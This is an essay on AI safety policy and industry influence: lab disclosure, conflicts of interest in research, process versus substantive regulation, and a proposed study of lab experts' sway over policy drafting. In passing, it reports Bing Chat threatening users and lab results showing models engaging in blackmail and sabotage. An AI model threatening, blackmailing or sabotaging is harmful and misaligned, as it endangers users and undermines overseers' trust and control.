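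Their argument begins with what companies choose to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler associations survive and are harder to spot. Unprecedented disasters produce no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers to discount the warnings.

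Casper and colleagues then draw a parallel with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which sponsored research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products and used that doubt to argue that it was too soon to act. To show the similarity, they print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess which one concerns AI. The exercise is effective but proves little about motive, since someone who sincerely thinks the evidence is thin would use the same words. The case against the tobacco companies relied on records of what they knew and hid.

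The best part of the paper is its practical proposal, which separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels now, because they supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

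Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that the leading labs have already promised to do the most demanding ones. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. I find the second answer stronger than the first. Registering a model is cheap, but an outside assessment can be expensive, and a voluntary promise is less of a burden than a legal duty because a company can drop it.

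They mainly criticized *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. It said the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing tools already make possible. Labs produced much of the evidence on marginal risk from biological weapons, so a government that waited for that evidence would partly be waiting for the companies it meant to regulate.

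Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded firms such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article gave only their personal views. Readers still could not tell which authors had a stake in which companies, so the note did not resolve the complaint, though it did address any concern that the companies had dictated the text.

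The missing disclosures do not explain the article's position, though. Twelve other people signed it, including Arvind Narayanan, whose scepticism about AI forecasts has nothing to do with a start-up. The two sides were also closer than the quarrel suggests. The 2024 article called for incident reporting and a registry, and the critics thanked Bommasani and co-author Dawn Song for discussing the issues with them. By June 2025 the California working group, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, had endorsed several of the measures on the critics' list.

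### Ties that papers leave out

Undisclosed ties seem to be common in technology research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years covered by each journal's disclosure policy.

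They found such a tie in 49% of the articles, but one was visible to readers in only 20%. Of 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Most of the 1,210 authors had no ties. A tenth of all the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and those who published most often in these journals were the most likely to have ties. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that the team could check.

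Papers with company ties had roughly twice the impact of the rest, and government and other policy documents cited them more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to know why. Companies may publicise the work, or they may have better data and choose researchers who were already successful. Papers with ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame their users, but it could also reflect which data they were willing to share.

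This study counts even slight ties to industry. An article would qualify if one of its ten authors had written a paper with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier. The study does not directly address AI safety, but it shows how much the measured industry share depends on the definition of a tie. Under this looser definition, the industry share of the biology references in the International AI Safety Report would probably be well above the 22% found using the report's own rule.

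In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues explain how company funding can distort a field without any dishonesty, a process they call "industrial selection". Suppose some researchers look for the causes of harm in users and others in products. A company funds the first group without interfering in its work. Members of that group publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. The field now leans towards the company's preferred explanation, even though nobody has changed an opinion or falsified a result.

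Something similar could happen in AI safety through labs' hiring and donors' grants. But the examples in the 2025 paper come mostly from social media, where companies had reason to play down harm. The idea that companies bury unfavorable research does not explain why frontier labs have published alarming results about their own models, including blackmail and sabotage.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

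Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer an explanation. They argue that safety work can itself help a company to avoid binding rules, whether or not the work makes anyone safer. Their account of model evaluations goes roughly like this:

1. Companies describe their tests as rigorous, so officials can rely on promises that take effect when a test shows a dangerous ability.
2. The same companies describe the science of testing as young, so officials should pay for more research before they write detailed law.
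3. Government institutes and academics do the research, which makes the tests look more authoritative.
4. The voluntary promises then look sufficient.

AI companies have cited the immaturity of safety science when advising governments on policy. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In his 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei argued that because the science was young, the state should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, he had told the Senate that testing was immature but had still asked for mandatory tests. The state of the science therefore did not by itself settle whether to regulate. Legislators who hear that a field is too young for rules can ask what the speaker thinks should happen in the meantime.

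Yew and Judge chose examples to illustrate a mechanism and did not measure how often it works. They did not look for cases in which safety research led to stricter law, though some exist. California, New York and the EU turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties, which is evidence against the idea that the frameworks prevented legislation. The mechanism may have worked in a milder form, by leading legislators to let companies set their own thresholds.

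The theory can also become impossible to refute. If hiding a danger and publishing one are both taken as signs that a lab is protecting itself from regulation, nothing a lab does with its findings can count against the theory. The action a company asks officials to take on a finding is a better guide to its interests than whether it published the finding.

### When labs disagree and governments refuse

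AI companies often want different policies, and any account of a single industry steering policy has to address that. Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support, while OpenAI opposed it. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open models in SB 1047. By 2026 Anthropic was telling California that powerful open-weight models needed safety tests before release.

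Governments have also turned down much of what the labs requested. Congress passed neither Altman's licences nor Amodei's mandatory tests. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the institute that lab researchers had helped to build. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, less than a year later, the administration's disdain had given way to "something that resembles a mild panic". By then the National Security Agency was using a new AI model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Trying a model for themselves apparently persuaded these officials after years of warnings from the labs had not. They no longer had to take a company's word, but they still depended on one for the evidence because a lab had built the model.

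The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that AI companies follow a strategy of welcoming oversight in general and resisting it once it becomes specific. It takes the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a sign that the government had accepted "industry-centered expertise" as its guide, and notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a narrow bill. This account describes OpenAI in 2024 fairly well but Anthropic less well, since Anthropic negotiated over the bill and then gave it qualified support.

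A government's rejection of a company's advice may still suit the company. When Congress ignores a lab's request for licensing, the lab remains free to release what it likes, and Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less keen in private. Such refusals are therefore good evidence that lab safety experts do not control policy, but much weaker evidence that companies don't. The whistleblower protection in SB 53 is stronger evidence that companies don't control policy, because it became law despite opposition from trade associations.

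### How to isolate the effect of lab expertise

Neither these studies nor Leach's study of Senate hearings can show what officials would have done without advice from the labs. A better study would also need to separate the effects of what researchers know, who employs them, and whether their advice suits their employer, since these usually occur together. The drafting of a single document, such as the International AI Safety Report or the EU code, would be a good case to study.

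1. Obtain every comment on the drafts, with the writers' replies.
2. Remove the names, and ask independent specialists to rate each requested change for accuracy and to judge whether it would help or hurt the labs.
3. Compare how often the writers accepted requests of similar quality from serving lab researchers, company policy staff, former lab employees, academics and civil society groups.
4. Check whether each accepted request altered the final text in a way that mattered.

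Including former employees makes the comparison more informative, because they know much of what serving researchers know but are no longer paid by the company. If writers accepted requests for changes from both groups equally often, and more often than requests from academics, inside knowledge would be the likely reason. If serving researchers' requests were accepted more often only when the change helped their employer, the company's bargaining power would be a more natural explanation.

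Without the last step, a study of public comments could easily mistake being cited for having influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject what they wanted, apparently to protect the rule in court. Other researchers, including Susan Webb Yackee, have found that businesses do have outsized influence on final rules, so the extent of company influence is unsettled even for ordinary regulation.

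Such a study would need many comments. If writers accepted 40% of requests from lab researchers and 30% of comparable requests from academics, the study would need about 350 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if a few people sent most of the requests. One report might not produce enough requests, but several editions together could.

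An experiment could test the effect of the employer's name more directly. Researchers could give legislative staff the same briefing on AI risks, but randomly describe its author as either a lab researcher or a university researcher. Both descriptions would be truthful if the author had worked at both. If the two groups of staff ranked the risks differently or chose different remedies, the description would be the cause. The experiment would not show whether the effect lasts through the months of lobbying and redrafting between a briefing and a vote.
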